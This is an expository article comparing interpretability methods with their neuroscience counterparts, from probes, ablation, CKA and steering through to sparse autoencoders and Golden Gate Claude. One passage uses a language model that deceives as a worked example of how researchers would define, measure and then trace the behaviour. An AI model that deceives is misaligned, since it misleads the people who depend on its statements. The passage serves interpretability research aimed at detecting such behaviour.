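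Interpretability has made progress since 2021, but the reply is still persuasive. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that explanations usually cover only a narrow set of a model's abilities, prompts or units. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as largely qualitative and notes that its researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

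Neuroscience also shows that people can learn useful things about a system despite very poor access to it. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward and changed what the animals did. This gave researchers a way to influence behaviour, but it did not explain how the brain computes the value of a reward. In late 2021, the AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, asked readers to imagine studying alien AI systems that they could not copy or pause, using 1960s technology and at most ten crude electrodes per system. Few would expect to find reward signals under those conditions, which resemble the ones neuroscientists worked in. Pope suggested that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, perhaps because their connections are sparser. He also thought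 that more people had tried to understand brains, and that some of the results were less impressive than they looked.

Complete access is most useful for testing explanations. Lindsay recommends using a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then running the experiment that would best test it. Such experiments are often impossible in a brain but quick and easy in a network. On the 6502, if a transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, other games should run without it. Jonas and Kording tested only three games, and running more could soon have shown that the hypothesis was wrong.

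## Neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers record what single units respond to, read information out of whole layers, compare one network's activations with another's, switch parts off, and push activations in chosen directions. Neuroscientists use the same methods on brains, and they have argued for decades about what each kind of result proves. Interpretability researchers have run into many of the same problems, though they can usually check their conclusions more directly.

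### What single units respond to

Researchers can study a unit much as Hubel and Wiesel studied cells, by noting which inputs activate it, and they often summarise the result as one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, modelled theirs on indices from systems neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class of images that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

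Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on selective units, such as one that responds almost only to cats. They switched off one unit at a time (or one feature map, in convolutional networks) and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

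The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with a measure that does count that information. The results were similar. They did not test selectivity for features smaller than a class, such as fur or wheels.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity by rewarding or penalising it during training. In one network, they reduced it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network they tried perform worse.

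Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, came to a more favourable view of single units. They studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the parts of the images where it was most active and compared them with the parts where another program found trees, snow, heads and so on. The score for a match is

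overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

The score is the area where a unit's active region and an object overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit is active over 60 pixels, trees cover 100, and 40 of those pixels are shared, the score is 40/120, or 0.33. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, although the training images had no object labels. One unit detected aeroplanes in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

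Bau and colleagues then switched units off. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Without the four most important units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy fell to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important, it fell to 53.5%, yet accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

This last figure helps reconcile the two studies. Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the network's overall performance, which can hide a large effect on one class. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 365 scene classes from 80% to 7%, the average falls by only 73/365, or 0.2 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already reported that removing one unit barely affected overall accuracy but seriously damaged accuracy on particular classes,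 and that the unit's selectivity was a fairly good guide to which classes.

The two studies also measured different kinds of selectivity. A unit that detects snow is easy to interpret, but its class selectivity could be modest because it may respond to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Bau and colleagues found that the most interpretable units were important to many classes, while units important to only one class, or none, were harder to interpret.

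Neurons in the brain, like units in artificial networks, can be hard to interpret because they respond to several things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read out the details of a task after excluding every neuron selective for those details. Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of several things. Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate those things.

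Many researchers no longer treat the single neuron as special. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts anything that yields one number per input as a unit to explain, including a direction in activation space. Such a direction may have a clearer meaning than a single neuron, but researchers still have to show that it affects what the network does.

### Information a network has and information it uses

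A probe, or decoder, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the property is present in the activations, but the network may not be using it.

Suppose a network judges whether film reviews are favourable, and its last hidden layer has two units. The first is 1 for favourable wording and −1 for unfavourable. The second is 1 if the review is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The output is

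1 × first unit + 0 × second unit

A probe can read the tense from this layer perfectly, but changing the second unit has no effect on the verdict.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained networks carry information they don't use. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, some on ordinary sentence pairs and others only on past-tense pairs, where tense is useless because it never varies. They then used probes to predict the tense of new sentences from each network. For the simplest network, the probes were right 82.4% of the time after ordinary training and 82.2% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. For each of the other three networks, the two figures were also within two percentage points of each other.

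Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%, which is still better than guessing. Ravichander and colleagues found in artificial tasks that a network can even encode a property that varies at random and has nothing to do with its task.

A powerful probe can also perform part of the computation itself. For example, if two units are each on or off, no weighted sum with a threshold can detect whether exactly one of them is on, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn to. The researcher might then credit the network with a computation that only the probe performs. Restricting probes to weighted sums reduces this risk but misses information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

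The direct way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words hidden from a text. They trained a probe, found the direction it relied on, and erased that direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

where h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 2, and h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The product of h′ and w is zero, so this probe can no longer tell anything from it. Elazar and colleagues repeated the step with new probes until none could beat the strategy of always giving the commonest answer.

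Erasing directions might harm a model regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also erased equal numbers of random directions. In the test below, the model's input included the word it had to predict, and before any erasure the model was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
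|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The model clearly depended on parts of speech, but it performed no worse without phrase boundaries, which the probes had decoded quite well. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could decode a property had almost no relation to how much removing it affected the model's performance.

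The control with random directions shows a limit of the method. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Word accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so little of the damage can be due to the loss of grammar in particular.

This test erased the properties only from the final layer. Earlier layers may have already used phrase boundaries, and a separate experiment examined this by applying the method to other layers. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, about one point more than erasing random directions did. The finding that phrase boundaries were unused therefore applies only to the final layer when the words are visible.

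Neuroscientists have found the same gap in people. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Present techniques are far from being able to erase one direction from a living brain's activity while leaving the rest alone.

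### Comparing representations

Two networks trained on the same images rarely have units that match one to one, just as no neuron in a monkey corresponds exactly to one in a person. Representational similarity analysis compares such systems without matching their parts. It describes each system by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, then compares those distances (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). *Representational maps in the brain* traces the idea to psychology and to recordings from single cells. In the best-known application, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared brain scans from people with recordings from monkeys' neurons, using the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects for both.

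The following example has three images and two small networks.

| Image | Network A (one unit) | Network B (two units) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| Dog | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Car | 2 | (2, 0) |

In network A, the distance between the cat and the dog is 0, and each is 3 from the car. In network B, the cat and the dog are 2 apart, and each is about 3.2 from the car. The analysis correlates the list 0, 3, 3 with the list 2, 3.2, 3.2. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, because both networks put the two animals closest together, even though only network B can distinguish a cat from a dog.

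More images would make a perfect score less likely, but an overall score can still be high when the networks differ on an important distinction.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the version most common in AI research, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and said that work on representational similarity in neuroscience had inspired them. CKA first subtracts each unit's average activation. For every pair of images, i and j, it then multiplies the two activations of each unit and adds up the products. Call the result Kᵢⱼ for one network and Lᵢⱼ for the other. The score is

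CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. For networks A and B this is 36/√(36 × 40), or about 0.95. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this formula partly because rotating a network's space of activations, or doubling every activation, leaves the score unchanged. The score does change if some directions are stretched more than others. An index that also ignored such stretching would be useless for wide layers, because it would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many units as there are images (unless some of the images' activations are redundant). With CKA, they could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which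 earlier measures had failed to do. They also found that early layers become similar even when networks train on different sets of images, while later layers do not.

Two networks can have a high similarity score without behaving alike. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2023) changed the score substantially by altering activations, with little effect on how the networks worked. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers could even set the scores between several layers to values chosen in advance.

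CKA also does not reliably detect differences in behaviour that already exist. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some were more accurate than others on photographs degraded by blur, fog or noise. If CKA tracked behaviour, networks that were more dissimilar by CKA should have differed more in accuracy, but the correlation ranged from −0.145 to 0.161 across 16 kinds of damage. A rival measure, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, did no better on this test, although it has done better on some others.

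Researchers can instead test function directly by stitching, which means joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checking whether the hybrid works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from stitching results and that its values have no intuitive meaning. Researchers still use CKA widely, some with explicit cautions. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) applies it to the later layers of networks and notes that a high score between two layers means they arrange the inputs similarly, though one layer may still transform the output of the other.

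Neuroscientists also have to estimate responses from noisy brain scans, and Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure* that the usual way of doing this introduces false similarities. Blood flow changes slowly, so responses to events that follow each other closely overlap in the scan. Network researchers don't have to estimate responses because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, they can record every activation directly.

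### Ablation and self-repair

To ablate part of a network, researchers usually fix its activation at some value, and the choice of value affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did less damage than setting them to their average, which is surprising because the average seems the more normal value. Researchers can also add noise or copy in the activation from a different input. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) likens ablation to lesions and to temporary methods such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

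Lesions and temporary silencing can give opposite results. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues studied Nif, a region of the zebra finch's brain that sends signals to the main area that controls song. Temporarily silencing Nif severely disrupted the birds' songs at once. Destroying it also disrupted the songs, but they recovered within days. The team also found that rats lost a learned movement while their motor cortex was silenced but recovered it after a permanent lesion.

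In the finches, the song area downstream of Nif had adapted to steady signals from it, and suddenly losing them disrupted the area's activity. After a permanent lesion, the area adjusted and the song came back. Someone who had only silenced Nif would have concluded that it was essential to producing a learned song.

Ablation can also mislead in language models, but there the downstream parts tend to make an ablated part look less important than it is. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from language models of several families and sizes. Later components often changed their activations in ways that partly compensated for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. A model does this within a single forward pass, without any change to its weights,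 whereas the finches needed days to recover.

Layer normalisation is one reason ablation can understate a head's contribution. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score of the correct word, everything else adds 6, and the final normalisation divides by a spread of 5. The score is 10/5 = 2, of which the head contributes 0.8. If the spread stayed at 5, removing the head would lower the score to 6/5 = 1.2. But the spread may fall to 4 without the head, which makes the score 6/4 = 1.5, a loss of only 0.5. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of units that counteract a head's contribution, and do so less when the head is removed.

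An ablation therefore measures both the effect of losing a part and the rest of the system's reaction to the loss. Researchers can separate the two by removing several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. Neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain were active during the wait. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone would not have revealed. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a comparable arrangement in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When they removed the attention heads that copied a person's name into the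 answer, other heads that were normally less active took over the copying.

Neurologists also compare the effects of damage to different brain regions. If damage to region A impairs speech but not navigation, navigation might be easier and so survive more damage. If damage to region B impairs navigation but not speech, that explanation fails, and the two abilities probably depend on at least partly separate machinery. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Network researchers can look for one by testing every ablation on several tasks, which takes only computing time.

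Researchers can also replace the activation of one part of a network with the one it had on another input, which neuroscientists can almost never do in a brain. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activations from the second prompt into the first changes the answer to "Rome", those activations are sufficient to produce that change. He and colleagues note that they may not be necessary, since the model could reach the same answer in another way. Results also vary with the choice of second prompt and how researchers score the change.

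### Steering and electrical stimulation

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while a network runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to subtract the average activations on one kind of text from those on another. If two units average (3, 1) on polite replies and (1, 2) on rude ones, v is (2, −1). Adding half of it to activations of (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5), and the model should become more polite.

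Neuroscientists do something similar with electrodes. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed a weak current through a small cluster of neurons that responded most strongly to one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a face-selective brain area in a patient awaiting surgery, who said the doctor's face had changed. These experiments showed that cells already known from recordings to respond to motion or faces also contribute to perceiving them.

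Current from an electrode spreads to all the cells near its tip and to fibres that pass by it. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to a layer's activations, so it changes every unit by a known amount, and researchers can repeat it on the same prompt as often as they like. But v can combine several properties. If the polite replies used to compute it were also longer and more formal, v will contain length and formality too. A large α pushes activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, and the text becomes incoherent.

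Successful steering also doesn't show how the network works when no one intervenes. Suppose the film-review network had a third unit with a weight of 5, whose activation was always zero on real reviews. Setting that activation to 1 would make the network classify every review as favourable, even though the unit has no effect on its ordinary classifications.

Context can change the effect too. Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of buildings, in which 20 units were associated with doors. Raising their activations where a window stood produced a door that suited the building in size and style, but doing so in the sky or on a tree usually produced nothing. The units provided something like a signal to draw a door, which later layers combined with information about the surroundings. Raising the activations in only one place would have given a misleading idea of what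 the units do.

### Which methods came from neuroscience

Neuroscience had a documented influence on two of these methods. Morcos and colleagues cite the recordings behind their selectivity index, and Kornblith and colleagues cite representational similarity analysis. However, the formula for the simplest form of CKA was not new, since it is equivalent to two older statistics, from 1951 and 1976.

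Probing developed largely independently of neuroscience. Ravichander and colleagues trace it through research on language processing, under names such as "auxiliary prediction" and "diagnostic classification". Neuroscientists were already familiar with the criticism that decodable information may go unused when Ravichander's and Elazar's groups demonstrated the problem in language models.

The interpretability community then went through a second round of rediscovery. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that the researchers who call their work mechanistic interpretability began with image networks and published mostly on blogs and forums. When they turned to language models, specialists in language processing accused them of "rediscovering" existing methods. Probing is now often classed as a mechanistic method, though it is older than the term.

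| Method in networks | Counterpart in neuroscience | How it reached network research |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | Selectivity of single cells | Adapted from neuroscience |
| CKA | Representational similarity analysis | Inspired by neuroscience, with a formula known in statistics |
| Probe | Decoder | Mostly developed separately |
| Ablation | Lesion or temporary silencing | Mixed: engineers also removed units to make networks smaller |
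| Swapping activations between inputs | Rarely possible | Mostly from statistical work on cause and effect |
| Steering | Electrical stimulation | Mixed: word-vector arithmetic, and a view of the brain that stresses patterns across many neurons |

Researchers who study artificial networks have made little use of encoding models, a standard tool in neuroscience. An encoding model predicts activity from known properties of the input, which is the reverse of what a decoder does. If grammar, topic and word position together predict 60% of the variation in a layer's activations, the other 40% depends on something nobody has identified. A paper by He and colleagues recommends encoding models because a successful probe doesn't show how much else a layer contains.

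### Frameworks for inferring a mechanism

Some researchers think neuroscience's lessons about inference are more useful than its techniques. In 2024, two groups, Martina Vilas and colleagues and He and colleagues, independently proposed that interpretability adopt the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out for the brain. He and colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal digits, and carries when a column exceeds nine. At the implementation level, gears or circuits perform these steps. Vilas and colleagues stress that each level constrains the others, because the algorithm has to solve the right problem and the parts have to be able to run it.

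He and his colleagues think that interpretability has worked mostly on implementation and neglected behaviour. To study deception, they would first define it and measure when a model does it. Then they would look for how the model represents the truth and its departure from it, and only after that for the units and heads responsible. Without the first step, a researcher may find a circuit for something other than deception.

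In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode text in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the procedure is the same for both. A researcher who assumed, without testing the model's behaviour, that it simply shifted letters would have searched for the wrong mechanism.

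Starting with behaviour can lead researchers to look for a mechanism that doesn't exist. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues that everyday terms such as "memory" may not match anything in the brain, and that researchers should first document what neurons do and then ask what it could be for. Similarly, "deception" might not match any single mechanism in a model if several unrelated processes all produce false statements.

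Hu and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, is about what researchers may conclude from each kind of result. It amounts to six questions:

- How much does the result depend on the way researchers measured it?
- Is the unit, direction or circuit they chose the right thing to study?
- Does the network use the information they found?
- What does a part do, beyond making a difference when it is gone?
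- How do the parts depend on one another?
- What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models?

Researchers can take these questions in any order and return to earlier ones. After the last, they may need to revisit the second, because in some language models the same procedure persists through training while the attention heads that carry it out change. An explanation based on particular heads would then be too narrow.

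Asking these questions would have caught most of the errors described above. For example, a study that only probed for phrase boundaries would have failed the third question. Hu and colleagues support their framework with examples from both fields, but they do not test whether people who follow it reach better explanations. The framework also leaves researchers to judge how much evidence is enough. They cannot take a standard from neuroscience, because it has few complete explanations to calibrate one against.

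### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor because engineers already knew how it worked. Interpretability researchers can go further and use networks with known mechanisms.

He and colleagues point to small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can use mathematics to guess what to look for. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer that added numbers and kept only the remainder after division by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network did something similar, representing numbers as points on several circles and combining the angles. Nanda and colleagues found the expected sine and cosine patterns in its activations. Removing them ruined the answers, but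 removing the other patterns did no harm. This ablation was persuasive because a definite hypothesis had predicted both results.

Other researchers build a known mechanism into a network. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can check an explanation against the program. The resulting weights are unusually tidy, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a trained network. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow a known program internally, which gave them weights more like those of ordinary models. A 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues included one of these networks alongside ordinary language models. On the task of finding which connections matter, some of the best methods estimated every connection's effect from the gradients that backpropagation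 computes, instead of ablating the connections one at a time.

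## Sparse coding, from visual cortex to language models

Sparse autoencoders came to interpretability from theoretical neuroscience, and their route is better documented than that of probes, ablation or steering. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to express a network's activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The underlying idea, sparse coding, began as an explanation of why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

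### A theory of simple cells

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings showed what simple cells respond to, but not why the cortex has them. One possible reason was that these cells encode natural scenes efficiently by exploiting their regular structure. Several groups had tested this by training networks on photographs, but none had obtained a full set of receptive fields like those of simple cells, each covering a small area and tuned to one angle and one scale.

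Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), succeeded by assuming that a few patterns out of a large set can describe any natural image. They wrote a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum:

I ≈ Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a pattern of light and dark, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. Leaving out a scaling constant, their program looked for the patterns and amounts that minimise

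Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term sums the squared errors over all pixels. The second is a penalty for using the patterns, and λ sets its size. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), and got similar results with each.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The program can rebuild the patch exactly from 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third alone. If the penalty is |a| and λ is 0.1, the weighted penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first description and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so the program chooses the second. Using 4.95 of the third pattern gives a slightly lower total than using 5, because the weighted penalty falls by more than the small error this introduces.

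The program first finds the best amounts for each patch, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. Most of the patterns turned into short bars and edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for the receptive fields of simple cells.

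Principal component analysis, an older method, did much worse. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, with each direction at right angles to the others. On natural images, it produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly looked unlike any known receptive field. It depends on correlations between pairs of pixels, which cannot capture an edge.

Olshausen and Field concluded that two aims, preserving information and keeping activity sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. That does not prove that the cortex runs their algorithm. They acknowledged that their account did not explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement, or why neurons at later stages of the visual pathway respond in more complicated ways. They thought a network with local connections could do the calculation, but other researchers objected that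 each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of many distant neurons.

In the two-pixel example, the dictionary has more patterns than the patch has pixels, so the same patch has several exact descriptions and the penalty determines which one is used. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case in detail in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Interpretability researchers later needed overcomplete dictionaries for language models.

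### More features than units

Many units in artificial neural networks are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the modern discussion of such polysemantic units began with observations of artificial networks. In 2013, for example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that single units in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

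A unit can be ambiguous even if the layer as a whole is not. Suppose a two-unit layer represents a cat's face by the activations (0.8, 0.6) and the front of a car by (0.8, −0.6). The first unit responds equally to both, but the two units together distinguish them. Each object corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and neither direction lies along a single unit.

The superposition hypothesis is that networks often don't give each feature its own unit because there are more useful features than units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested this on small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then recover it. One network had five features and two hidden units. When the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, in directions spread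 around a circle.

A network can represent five features as directions 72° apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activations along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each and replaces negative values with zero, only the first feature remains. But if the first and third features are both active with a strength of 1, their sum points along the second direction, with a length of 0.62. The same steps then leave only the second feature, which is absent, and remove the two that are present.

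Such errors are tolerable if they are rare. Two independent features that are each active on one input in 100 will both be active on only one in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that real networks approximately simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. They demonstrated superposition only in networks whose features they had chosen, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with.

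### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have long debated how many cells the brain uses to represent one thing. Elhage and colleagues borrow the example of a set of objects that come in four shapes and four colours. A brain could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as a "red triangle" neuron. It could use eight, one for each shape and one for each colour. Or it could use four, giving each object its own on-off pattern, since 2⁴ = 16. But then no neuron would have a simple meaning.

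The first scheme implies that your brain has a cell for your grandmother. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, neuroscientists joked about grandmother cells until they found something like them in people. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell in the hippocampus responded to many different pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

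These "concept cells" show that a single neuron can respond to very different representations of the same person, but not that each person is represented by only one cell or that each cell represents only one person. The researchers could show a patient only about a hundred pictures, so they would have been extraordinarily lucky to find a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston if there were only one. The same cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

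Cells with mixed selectivity are at the other extreme. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Their 2013 paper, which Hu and colleagues cite as a warning against relying on selective neurons, also explained why mixing might be useful. A weighted sum of one cell for A and one for B cannot detect that exactly one of them is present, a limit that simple probes share. But if a third cell fires only when both are present, the sum

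A + B − 2 × (A and B)

is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. In the recordings, this kind of mixing was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes.

Mixed selectivity and superposition give different reasons why a single unit responds to several features. In Rigotti's account, a combination of features is worth representing because later cells can use it. In superposition, unrelated features share units because there are more features than units, and the network still works despite the interference. An interpretability method that separates features can undo this accidental sharing, but it may hide a useful combination or have to list it as a separate feature.

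### From image patches to activations

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that sparse coding, which computer scientists call dictionary learning, was probably the most natural mathematical way to find features in superposition. They also noted that they were reversing the role it usually plays in neuroscience. In Olshausen and Field's theory, neurons provide a sparse description of a dense signal, the image. In a language model, the units' activations are themselves the dense signal, and researchers look for a sparse description of them.

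A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network of its own. For a list of activations x, an encoder calculates the strength of each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and wᵢ, bᵢ and c are learned. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

This is the 1996 objective with activations in place of pixels and the absolute value as the penalty (the features cannot be negative). The main change is that the encoder estimates the amounts in a single step, whereas Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best amounts for every patch.

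In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) said they chose the simpler method partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful search, like an overly powerful probe, might find features that the language model itself could not recover from its activations.

They had first tried training language models whose own units were sparsely active, which was closer to the original theory. This failed even when only one unit could be active at a time. Suppose the input contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different word, and the model has a single on-off unit. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three words. The average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, is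 ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit that responds to two features, even though sparse activity has ruled out superposition.

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and analysed its activations after training. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 units in its feedforward network. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They learned dictionaries of various sizes from eight billion activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. It included separate features for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences.

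Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked in parallel on small public models with several layers. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had GPT-4 describe it from samples of text, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, features scored far higher than single units or the components found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Scores also varied widely between features. Among the first five in one dictionary, a feature for the number 5 scored highest, at 0.57, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

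Cunningham and colleagues also tested how the features affected the model's output. Removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". This suggests the model uses the feature to predict contractions and possessives.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

A method that works on a one-layer model might fail on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's products. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

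One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, which tended to bring the conversation back to the bridge whatever people asked.

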